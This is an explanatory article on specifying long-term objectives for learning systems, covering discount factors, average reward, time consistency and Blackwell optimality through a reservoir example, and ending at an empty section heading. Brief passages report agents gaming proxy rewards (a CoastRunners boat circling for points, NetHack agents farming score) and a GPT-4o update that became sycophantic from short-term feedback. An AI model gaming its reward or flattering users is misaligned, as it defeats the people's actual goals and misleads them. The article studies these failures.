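# Specifying long-term objectives for learning systems

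## What a long-term objective has to settle

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system acts, observes what follows, and learns from a number that scores the result. Engineers use it to play games, steer robots, rank videos and turn language models into assistants. The designer has to decide which results score highly. When an action's consequences all arrive within seconds, this mostly means describing the task well. If the consequences continue for decades, the designer must also decide how much distant years count relative to near ones, how to evaluate a future that never ends, and who judges the results. A long-term objective is a rule that ranks whole futures, so that a system can choose between courses of action by what each leads to over time.

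In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) uses the term "reward specification" for giving a system its rewards, and notes that most researchers never have to do it because the standard benchmarks supply the rewards. Someone building a real application has to choose them, and that choice can determine whether the project succeeds.

### Agents, rewards and reward streams

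At each step, a system called the agent takes an action, and the world around it, called the environment, responds with an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to some time. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Each step has a reward, a number meant to measure how good that step was, and the sequence of rewards that a course of action yields over time is its reward stream. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) states the usual goal for the agent, which is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes.

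Much of the theory uses a simplified model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For a reservoir, the state might be the water level and the condition of the dam, and the action might be how much water to release this year. How the water reached that level doesn't matter. A designer can always relax this restriction by including more of the past in the state, but this makes the model larger and harder to manage.

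Murphy also separates tasks that end from tasks that may not. A game of chess or a chatbot conversation is an episode, and when it ends a new one begins. A continual task can run forever, so the sum of its rewards might grow without limit. For these tasks Murphy replaces the sum with the average reward per step, which can also change which policy is best.

### Three ways to run a reservoir

Suppose a system manages a town's reservoir and must commit to one of three plans. Each year's reward measures how well the water served the town that year.

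- "Drain" sells all the water at once. It gives 10 in the first year and 0 ever after.
- "Steady" releases only what the rivers bring in. It gives 1 every year.
- "Build" puts everything into a larger dam. It gives 0 for 20 years and 1.5 every year after that.

Although the facts in this example are certain, the instruction "do what is best over time" does not determine which plan to choose, because there is more than one way to score rewards over time. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), a paper on planning with uncertain models, lists four standard ways to turn a sequence of rewards into one score: the total up to a deadline, the total over all time, a discounted sum (in which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay), and the long-run average. Here are three of them, with several deadlines for the first.

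| Score | Drain | Steady | Build | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 years | 10 | 5 | 0 | Drain |
| Total over 30 years | 10 | 30 | 15 | Steady |
| Total over 100 years | 10 | 100 | 120 | Build |
| Total over all time | 10 | infinite | infinite | Steady and Build tie |
| Long-run average per year | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Build |

Any of the three streams can have the highest discounted sum, depending on how fast the weights shrink. The designer therefore has to decide how to weigh different times, and the streams themselves don't determine that choice. Steady overtakes Drain after year 10, and Build overtakes Steady after year 60, so starting on the dam is the better choice with a deadline of 61 years but not with one of 59.

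Without a deadline, it may not be possible to compare endless streams at all. Steady and Build both add up to infinity, so the total over all time cannot separate them, even though Build earns half a point more than Steady in every year from the twenty-first onwards. If good years worth +1 alternate with bad years worth −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles, so there is no all-time total. This is why *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* allows the all-time total only where no reward is negative.

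The table also assumes that each year can be scored separately. Some goals may not fit that form, such as having no two dry years in a row, or having each generation pass on at least as much water as it received. Meeting these goals depends on earlier years too, so a year's reward can't be calculated from its water level alone. The first goal is easy to handle by expanding the state to record whether the previous year was dry. The claim that every goal can be expressed as rewards is known as the reward hypothesis, and it is disputed.

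A learning system also does not know the three streams when it starts, so it has to find out by trying. Suppose it opens the sluices to see what happens. It collects 10, and the reservoir is empty for good. Every policy now yields 0, so the system's later conduct is faultless compared with the best that remains possible, but it has lost nearly everything it could have collected under the best policy from the first day. Somebody has to choose the standard of comparison, and laboratory practice tends to hide this choice because most experiments restart the environment after each attempt. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) set out ten desirable properties for agents that keep learning throughout one lifetime, and they rule out such restarts. They point out that a reset can replenish resources and undo earlier changes, which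 breaks the link between an action and its later consequences. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten properties under these conditions.

The people in the town who go without during Build's first 20 years are mostly not the people who benefit later. Residents polled in year 10 might well vote to stop. Residents polled in year 40 might be grateful, perhaps partly because they grew up in a place that the project shaped. The objective therefore has to settle whose evaluation counts and when. The timing is easy to overlook, but if the plan changes what people value, the choice of plan partly determines how they will judge it.

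Last, someone has to be able to tell how the plan is going. Build yields zero every year for 20 years, just as a failed dam would. An operator who must decide in year 5 whether to continue needs some other sign, such as construction progress, and a reason to think it predicts the result in year 21. The operator is then judging the plan by a substitute for the outcome that matters.

### The intended objective and the proxy

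That substitution is general. The reservoir example assumed that the rewards measure what the town cares about, but no designer can simply assume this in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from a proxy reward function, which the agent maximises. The intended objective is the one people would want pursued, and the proxy objective is the measurable one the system optimises in its place.

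The running example is an agent that maintains a company's software. Its proxy for the designer's preferences could be a count of the tests that the code passes, or a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of results, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It could also come from a written statement of principles, or from a mixture of these. Whatever the method, the designer sends the agent a message of limited length. Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy built from a fixed-length message of *k* bits can hold at most *k* bits of information about the designer's preferences. If the designer has not considered what the agent should do in year 40, they cannot expect the message to cover it.

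A proxy can give different numbers from the intended objective as long as it ranks the possible results in the same order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. A proxy can fail this test even if every number it records is correct. Suppose the intended objective for the reservoir is the total reward over 100 years, which is 120 for Build, 100 for Steady and 10 for Drain. If the proxy records each year's reward perfectly but stops after five years because the operator's contract ends then, the scores become 0, 5 and 10, and the order is reversed. Measuring each year's reward more accurately would not fix the ranking.

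*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, gives two reasons for using a proxy: the true objective may be too hard to state precisely, or success may be too rare to learn from. It illustrates the second with NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this, but agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters.

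Dharna and colleagues also describe the better-known case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. An agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, without having to finish the race. The two cases probably call for different remedies, though they look alike. The boat racer's designers could plausibly have rewarded finishing, but the designers of the NetHack agents had nothing so direct to reward. Their situation is more common with long-term objectives, because the outcome that matters comes late and rarely.

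### Quick feedback and lasting use

Many systems now in use are in this position. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a video-streaming service that receives feedback at three speeds. Clicks arrive immediately, viewer return rates weekly, and subscription renewals monthly. The slower signals are closer to what the company wants, but they are much scarcer, and each follows many separate recommendations, so it is hard to tell which recommendation deserves the credit. Existing methods mostly optimise the fast signal, but Rastogi and colleagues note that even a policy that is perfect for clicks can do substantially worse on renewals.

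The mismatch is sharper for language models, because people use them for more than choosing a film. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for models optimised for long-term well-being. They observe that developers train assistants largely on labels collected within a single session, where a rater picks the better of two responses. People then bring these assistants their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, and companies rarely find out whether a conversation later changed what somebody did. On this account, developers have by default set the horizon at the end of the turn and counted only the current user's interests. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the example of a tutoring system that seems helpful while it weakens the student's long-term learning. They add that the person typing is often not the only one affected,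 and that the others may include future users.

OpenAI has described such a failure in its own product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after the model became excessively flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company had been using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That is surely an improvement, but it leaves open most of the questions raised by the reservoir example. "Long-term" could mean a month or a decade, and a user who is satisfied after a year with an assistant may be judging by standards that the assistant helped to form.

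Looking further ahead during training helps, at least over short distances. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out that a model can write a good introduction and a good conclusion, earn high marks for each, and still leave the user with an incoherent article. They scored each response by simulating how the conversation might continue, and trained a model on those scores. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the new model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. When they compared rewards that looked one, two and three turns ahead, longer windows generally did better. But *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training for emotional support worked best with a window of two turns, because further turns added more noise than information.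 These results concern what a training method can estimate reliably, not how far ahead an emotional-support agent ought to care. In both projects, the long term is a later part of the same conversation.

Tasks at work have been getting longer too. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, raised the number of tasks in its test suite that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Training on the outcome of a whole task covers a longer period than training on the next reply, and Zhou and colleagues credit it with great success where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. But the check happens when the task ends, so it doesn't measure the later effects of the finished work.

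There is little evidence about how prolonged use affects people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 participants seek advice from a language model every day for five days, and compared a standard model with two personalised ones. People who used the personalised models came to differ in how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers say the effect of sustained interaction is poorly understood, and a five-day study cannot show whether such differences grow or fade over a year.

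## Weighing rewards by their delay

The commonest way to compare reward streams is by their discounted sums. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, so a stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … scores

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the rewards stay within fixed limits, this total is finite even for an endless stream, so Steady and Build no longer both have infinite totals. Drain scores 10 whatever γ is, Steady scores 1/(1 − γ), and Build, with its 20-year delay, scores 1.5γ²⁰/(1 − γ).

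| γ per year | Drain | Steady | Build | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | Drain |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 10.8 | Steady |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 122.7 | Build |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,470 | Build |

Steady overtakes Drain at γ = 0.9, where 1/(1 − γ) reaches 10. Build overtakes Steady at a γ of about 0.98, where 1.5γ²⁰ reaches 1. A designer who sets γ to 0.97 rather than 0.99 has therefore decided against building the dam, perhaps without realizing it.

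### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Discount factors are easier to compare as lengths of time. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and those from step *h* onwards add up to γʰ/(1 − γ), so the share beyond the first *h* steps is γʰ. The effective horizon is the number of steps that holds half of the total weight, and setting γʰ to one half gives *h* = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the effective horizon this way for any weights with a finite sum. The effective horizon is about 13.5 steps for γ = 0.95, 69 steps for 0.99 and 693 steps for 0.999.

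Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect the agent's choice. At γ = 0.95, a dam that takes 20 years to build would still beat Steady if it yielded more than 2.8 a year. But a distant reward has to be large to matter, and Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. No single value of γ suits every task, because for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

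### Why the weights are usually exponential

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a reason for shrinking the weight by the same fraction at each step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), he derived exponential discounting from two conditions on preferences, stationarity and impatience.

Stationarity requires that if two streams begin with the same reward, deleting that first step and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change their ranking. Impatience means that a good reward is better sooner than later. Suppose a stream's score is a weighted sum w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, which assumes that the value of a reward at one step doesn't depend on what happens at other steps. Take one stream that gives only a reward *x* at step 1, and another that gives only a reward *y* at step 2, with *x* and *y* chosen so that the streams tie. Then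 w₁x = w₂y. Both streams give 0 at step 0, so by stationarity they must still tie when we delete that step, and so w₀x = w₁y. Dividing one equation by the other gives w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀. The same argument works at every later step, so each weight is a constant multiple γ of the one before, and impatience makes γ less than 1.

Stationarity is less clearly a reasonable demand. It requires the town to treat the gap between this year and next year the same as the gap between years 101 and 102. Someone might well care a lot about having water now rather than next year, but hardly care which of two years a century away has the better supply. That person's weights fall steeply at first and then level off.

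### Preferences that reverse

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay *t* the weight 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means more impatience. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 that day to $110 the next. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.2 per day reproduce this reversal. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Five days before the first payment, both are worth 50. On the day itself, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7, so the agent takes the smaller sum. An exponential discounter with daily discount factor γ never switches, because it compares 100 with 110γ on every date.

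An agent is time-consistent if a plan it judges best today is still the one it judges best when the later steps arrive. Lattimore and Hutter show that this holds in every environment if and only if the agent's later weights on rewards are a rescaled copy of its original ones. Formally, let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time *k* puts on a reward at time *t*. Then for each *k* there must be a positive number α such that d(k, t) = α·d(1, t) for all *t* from *k* onwards.

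Rescaling the weights is harmless because multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Any other change alters the ratio between the weights of two dates, which reverses the agent's preference between some pair of rewards on those dates. Suppose that on day 1 the agent gives a reward on day 31 0.9 times the weight of one on day 30, but by day 30 it gives the later reward only 0.8 times the weight. If it can have 100 on day 30 or 118 on day 31, then on day 1 it values the later reward at about 106 on day 30 and plans to wait. When day 30 arrives, it values the later reward at only about 94 and takes the 100 instead.

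The harm can be much greater than a few dollars. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect one payment and end the game, where the payment is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent counts only the present step and the next, waiting one more step always looks better than collecting, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the first four payments at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at the third step and does. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of moving window as the first agent, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare there because few games have payoffs of this kind. They also prove that the loss can't exceed a sum of the differences between the weights used at different times, so rounding errors, or a cut-off at a great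 enough depth, do little damage.

An agent that knows its weights will shift can do better by treating its later selves as other players and predicting their moves. In the waiting game, it can pass at the first step and collect at the second, because it foresees that its third-step self would pass, so waiting past the second step would gain it nothing. But collecting at the first step is part of another equally stable solution, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

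### Weights that slide and weights that stay put

The consistency test permits many schemes besides exponential discounting. It is restrictive only for sliding weights, which depend on the delay from the present and start afresh at each step. With sliding weights, tomorrow's weight for the day after tomorrow equals today's weight for tomorrow. Together with the rescaling condition, this means the ratio between neighbouring weights must be constant. Exponential discounting is therefore the only consistent sliding scheme, a result the economist Robert Strotz first derived in 1955.

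Any list of weights is consistent if the weights are attached to calendar dates. A contract that counts every year up to year 30 equally and ignores the rest is therefore consistent, while an operator who always looks 30 years ahead is not. But consistency doesn't make the contract a good objective. If the operator may drain the reservoir in any year, the best policy under the contract is to run it steadily for 29 years and sell everything in the thirtieth, for a total of 39 instead of 30, and the operator will never have a reason to change that plan.

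Power discounting also weights rewards by date, in proportion to a power of the date such as 1/t². Hutter analyses a similar scheme with weights 1/(t(t + 1)). The weights from year *k* onwards add up to 1/*k*, and those from year 2*k* onwards add up to half that, so the effective horizon at age *k* is *k* years. The agent becomes more farsighted as it ages but never revises a plan, because the relative weight of any two dates stays the same whenever it evaluates them. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance, and notes that people of a given age seldom plan much further ahead than they have already lived.

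A drawback of this weighting is that a new agent put in charge of the reservoir would empty it in its first year, long before it became patient enough to prefer building a dam. At age *k*, the agent scores Drain at 10/(k(k + 1)), Steady at 1/k and Build at 1.5/(k + 20), so it prefers Drain before age 9 and Build only after age 40. The designer could start the agent's clock at 41, but that would be choosing a timescale after all.

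### What the discount functions do in practice

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested these functions in a planning agent that already knew its environment, so its choices could not be explained by ignorance of the rewards. At every step the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue a six-step walk that gave 1,000 on the last step and nothing before it. Taking the 4 sent the agent back to the start of the walk. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward collected 792, and one that always walked collected 33,000.

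The exponential agent never departed from its plan. It collected a total reward of 792 when γ was 0.4 or below and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or above, and wavered between the two policies at 0.5. The hyperbolic agent was inconsistent at only one of the settings tried, κ = 1.8. There, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off, but it never set off and finished with 792. The power-discounting agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and eventually only walked, for a total of 15,412.

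The agent behaved as the theory predicts, but the settings don't match the printed formulas. With κ = 1.8, a reward on the sixth step has a weight of 0.1, so the walk is worth 100 and six small rewards are worth roughly 8. An exact planner would therefore start walking at once. The power formula also favours walking from the first step. The difference may arise because the agent planned with an approximate tree search.

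Procrastination does appear in exact arithmetic if the reward for the walk is 100 rather than 1,000, κ is 1, and the agent plans seven steps ahead. Leaving now is worth 100/6 + 4/7 = 17.2, taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 100/7 = 18.3, and never leaving is worth 10.4. At every step, the best plan is to leave at the next one, so the agent never leaves.

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) tested how much inconsistency hurts the performance of learning agents. They trained two kinds of hyperbolic discounter on 50 Atari video games, with three runs per game. The baseline, a method from 2019, restarts its reward weights at every step. Their own agent keeps the weights it had at the start of the episode, so it has to know how much time has passed. It outperformed the baseline in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. The advantage remained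 when they also told an inconsistent agent how much time had passed. Keeping the original weights also makes the agent more patient as an episode goes on. With κ = 1, one step of delay halves a reward's weight at the start but reduces it by only an eleventh by the tenth step. Part of the gain may come from this patience, since a game's score does not discount late points.

The effect of the weights' shape also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid world, Moghimi and colleagues compared exponential weights (γ = 0.8) with hyperbolic ones (κ = 1) for an agent choosing among six gambles at different distances. Under hyperbolic weights, a risk-neutral agent switched from a gamble four moves away to one two moves away, while a strongly risk-averse agent switched from a certain reward eight moves away to a nearly safe one twelve moves away. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first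 and more slowly later, so they do not simply make an agent more impatient.

### What γ stands for

Moghimi and colleagues list several largely unrelated reasons for discounting. The discount factor γ can represent how strongly someone prefers earlier rewards to later ones. It can be the probability that the process continues for another step. It can also be a setting that helps a learning algorithm work, because estimates of distant rewards are noisy and training tends to become unstable as γ approaches 1. Rawat observes that economists treat the discount factor as a basic part of a person's preferences, whereas reinforcement learning researchers treat it as something to tune.

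If γ expresses a preference for earlier rewards, the designer has to justify it, and many philosophers deny that a benefit's date is any reason to count it for less. The designer can instead treat γ as the probability that the process continues, which requires evidence. If the process has a 5 percent chance of ending each year and nothing counts afterwards, then γ = 0.95 gives the expected total of undiscounted rewards, so even an agent with no impatience should use it. A single number is right only if the risk is the same whatever the agent does. Neglecting a dam, for example, raises the chance that it fails, and a designer who wants the agent to take that into account needs a discount factor that varies by transition.

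In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive discount rates from such hazards. Under their rule, an agent should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. Suppose a resource grows by the same amount each year and the discount rate is 5 percent. In year *t* the resource grows by a fraction 1/*t*, so the best time to collect is year 20. In year 5, waiting until year 25 would multiply the reward by 5 and divide its weight by only 2.7, so the agent waits. In year 25, waiting five more years would multiply the reward by 1.2 but divide its weight by 1.28, so it collects. An observer who saw only these choices would think the agent had become less patient, though its discount rate has not changed. Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that inferring an agent's discount rate from its choices requires knowing how it expects rewards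 to grow.

They also show how hyperbolic weights can arise without any odd attitude to time. If the agent doesn't know the hazard, and its uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percent a year, then averaging over the possible hazards gives a reward t years away the weight 1/(1 + 0.05t). This agent is consistent if it learns from its survival. Surviving 20 years is evidence that the hazard is low, so its estimate falls to 2.5 percent. Its updated weights are then proportional to the original weights for the same dates, so it passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. An agent that returned to its first estimate every morning would start with the same curve but keep changing its plans.

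It is a mistake to treat a discount factor chosen for convenience as a statement of preference. Suppose the reservoir's engineers find that training becomes unreliable above 0.95 and leave γ there. The system then recommends Steady over Build, by 20 to 10.8. If the council takes this as the town's judgement, it accepts that water a century from now matters about 0.6 percent as much as water today, which nobody proposed. If the real concern was that the scheme might end, and the chance of that is one in a thousand each year, the right value is 0.999 and Build wins by 1,470 to 1,000. If the engineers instead keep γ = 0.95 but switch from yearly to monthly decisions, the effective horizon drops from 13.5 years to 13.5 months.

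The setting also changes what the agent bothers to find out. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe option and a risky one that a single trial will reveal as good or bad. Let the safe option pay 0.6 per step, and let the risky one have a 10 percent chance of paying 1 and otherwise pay 0. A trial costs 0.5 in expected reward and brings an expected gain of 0.04 on every later step. At γ = 0.9 those gains are worth 0.36 and the agent never tries. At γ = 0.99 they are worth almost 4 and it tries at once. (γ also affects how much an optimal agent gains by keeping its options open.)

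A designer can avoid the confusion by writing down the intended weights separately and scoring the finished policy with them, whatever γ the training used. Lamont and colleagues did something similar when they judged their agents by average reward. Taking 4 at every step was correct if γ = 0.3 was the intended weighting, but if it was only a training setting, the agent missed more than 32,000 of a possible 33,000.

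### Measured time preferences of language models

A language model that gives advice or carries out long tasks also chooses between sooner and later outcomes, even if no developer has set a discount factor for it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with public weights. They gave it pairs of near-term and long-term options and trained simple classifiers to predict its choice from the activity in each layer. They also copied activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which parts changed the answer. These methods, along with approximations that need less compute, pointed to layers 17 to 35, particularly the attention component of layer 24. In these layers, the model represented time horizons from seconds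 to centuries roughly in order. This ordering turned into a two-way choice within the few tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply.

Adding a fixed vector to the activity at layer 22 made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, but a somewhat larger vector degraded the text. The best layers for changing the choice were not the best for predicting it, so a time preference that can be read from a layer can't necessarily be controlled there.

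Rios-Sialer and colleagues then measured behaviour with a standard 27-question test that offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers. Typical people in the original human study had a κ of 0.013 per day, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days. The Qwen model's κ was 0.0025, at which this takes 400 days. When the researchers varied the later sum to find where each answer flipped, the implied discount rates were much higher and differed widely between questions, so the low κ is not good evidence of unusual patience. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it sometimes took $31 today over $620 in a week.

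*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar disorder in other models, which were offered a choice between a smaller sum sooner and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Most of them, including several reasoning models, did not shift towards waiting in the regular way that any normal discount function requires. It is also uncertain whose preferences such tests measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one model's explanation that its answers were an estimate of how impatient people usually are. A model's account of itself is weak evidence of how it works, but it would be unsurprising if training on human text led a model to imitate human impatience.

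For anyone setting a long-term objective, the most useful test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues involved deadlines. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline by which the result had to count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time. The Qwen model still picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The strongest models tested, including GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases.

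With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time, and the order of the options made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94 percent of the time when the prompt listed it second and 17 percent when the prompt listed it first. If a town asked a model like Sonnet 4.6 to choose between Steady and Build without saying which years count, the answer might depend on which option was listed first.

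## Judging by the long-run average

Choosing a discount factor means choosing a timescale, which here means deciding how patient the town is. The average reward requires no such choice. It is the total reward over the first *m* steps divided by *m*, in the limit as *m* grows. If outcomes are random, the usual definition takes the expected total. Build averages 1.5(*m* − 20)/*m* over its first *m* years, which is 1.2 after 100 years, 1.47 after 1,000 and 1.5 in the limit. This limit is higher than Steady's 1 and Drain's 0.

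Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose average reward as the objective for agents that keep learning over a long life with limited computing power. It favours skills that take a long time to acquire, and it gives no credit for remembering a task that will never come up again. Some averages swing forever without settling, so Kumar and colleagues score a policy by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning. (Average reward is also a common target for translating logical goals into rewards.)

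### A tie between building now and building later

A fourth plan, "Dawdle", leaves the site idle for 20 years before starting the dam. It gives 0 for 40 years and 1.5 every year after that. Its long-run average is 1.5, the same as Build's, although the town loses 20 good years worth 30 points. Waiting a million years before building would give the same average because, as Hutter notes, no finite initial stretch affects the limit.

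Kumar and colleagues accept that two agents get the same score if they differ only in that one performs very badly for its first 10,000 steps. But they suspect that this limitation rarely matters in continual learning, because a slow learner in a changing world falls behind again and again. Their example is an agent that chooses between two coins of unknown bias. If new coins keep replacing the old ones, an agent that learns faster gets a higher average. This argument applies only to delays that recur. The town builds its dam only once, so the 20 wasted years don't affect its long-run average.

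### Agents that delay forever

An agent can't always plan for an endless future by finding the best policy for a lifetime of *m* steps and then letting *m* grow. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, the agent receives a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* when it first acts, at step *k*. With a lifetime of 10 steps, it should act at step 10 and collect 0.9, and with a lifetime of 1,000, it should act at step 1,000 and collect 0.999. As the lifetime grows, the best time to act gets later, and in the limit the agent never acts and gets nothing.

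The payments are much like those in the previous section's waiting game, but the delay has a different cause. That agent looked only one step ahead and kept revising its plan, while this one looks ahead to the end of its life and never revises. With an endless lifetime, no date is best, because acting one step later always pays more. Average reward doesn't help, since a single payment spread over endless steps averages 0. Acting at step 100, which collects 0.99, therefore ties with never acting.

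Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a second example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for *s* consecutive days can then take *s*² days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives none. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. In general, an agent with a lifetime of *m* days works for *s* days, where *s* + *s*² = *m*, and its average reward approaches 1 as *m* grows. But the working period grows too, so the limiting policy is to work forever, which yields 0. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would average 2/3.

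In this case the failure does show up in the average reward, and a best policy exists: work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. Working days become an ever smaller share of the total, so the average approaches 1. The designer should have taken the limit of each policy's score and then optimised, instead of optimising for each finite lifetime and then taking the limit of the resulting policies. Hutter was unsure how much this matters in practice. A fixed, extremely long lifetime might be good enough, or the choice of horizon might be a central problem for any system that plans.

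### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The tie between Build and Dawdle calls for a second criterion. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe a family of them, based on how a policy's discounted value behaves as γ approaches 1:

discounted value = average/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0

The bias measures what a policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run average. For the reservoir streams, it is the limit, as the number of years grows, of the running total minus the average times the number of years. After *m* years Build has collected 1.5(*m* − 20), which is 30 less than 1.5*m*, so its bias is −30.

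| Stream | Long-run average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0 | 10 |
| Steady | 1 | 0 |
| Build | 1.5 | −30 |
| Dawdle | 1.5 | −60 |

A bias-optimal policy has the highest average and, among policies that tie on the average, the highest bias. Drain has the highest bias of all but loses on the average, and Build beats Dawdle by 30. (The overtaking comparisons of the next section reach the same verdict from running totals.)

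Policies with equal averages can also have equal biases. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which two policies both collect a total reward of 2 and then enter a state that gives no reward. Their averages and biases are equal, but one policy has the higher discounted value for every γ between 0 and 1. That policy is Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell introduced this criterion in 1962. Build's discounted value is Dawdle's divided by γ²⁰, so Build has the higher value at every γ between 0 and 1. Build also has a higher value than Steady and Drain once γ exceeds about 0.98, so it is the Blackwell-optimal choice among the four.

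Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) outlines the classical proof. For any discount factor γ, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and there are only finitely many such policies. The discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the ranking of any two policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1. After the last change, a policy that is optimal stays optimal.

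The guarantee fails when there are infinitely many states, unless the environment satisfies further conditions. The single-payment game, for example, has infinitely many states because each state has to record an ever-growing date. The best time to act is around step 10 at γ = 0.99 and around step 100 at γ = 0.9999. The best policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

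In a finite MDP, the criterion also lets designers use ordinary discounted methods. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that there is always a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal and therefore also has the highest average. The threshold is hard to find because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance. Setting γ extremely close to 1 isn't safe either, because limited numerical precision then hides the finer distinctions between policies, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out. At γ = 0.999999, Build scores about 1,499,970 and Dawdle 1,499,940, so an estimation error of a hundredth of a percent could reverse their ranking.

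### Shorter reasoning from language models

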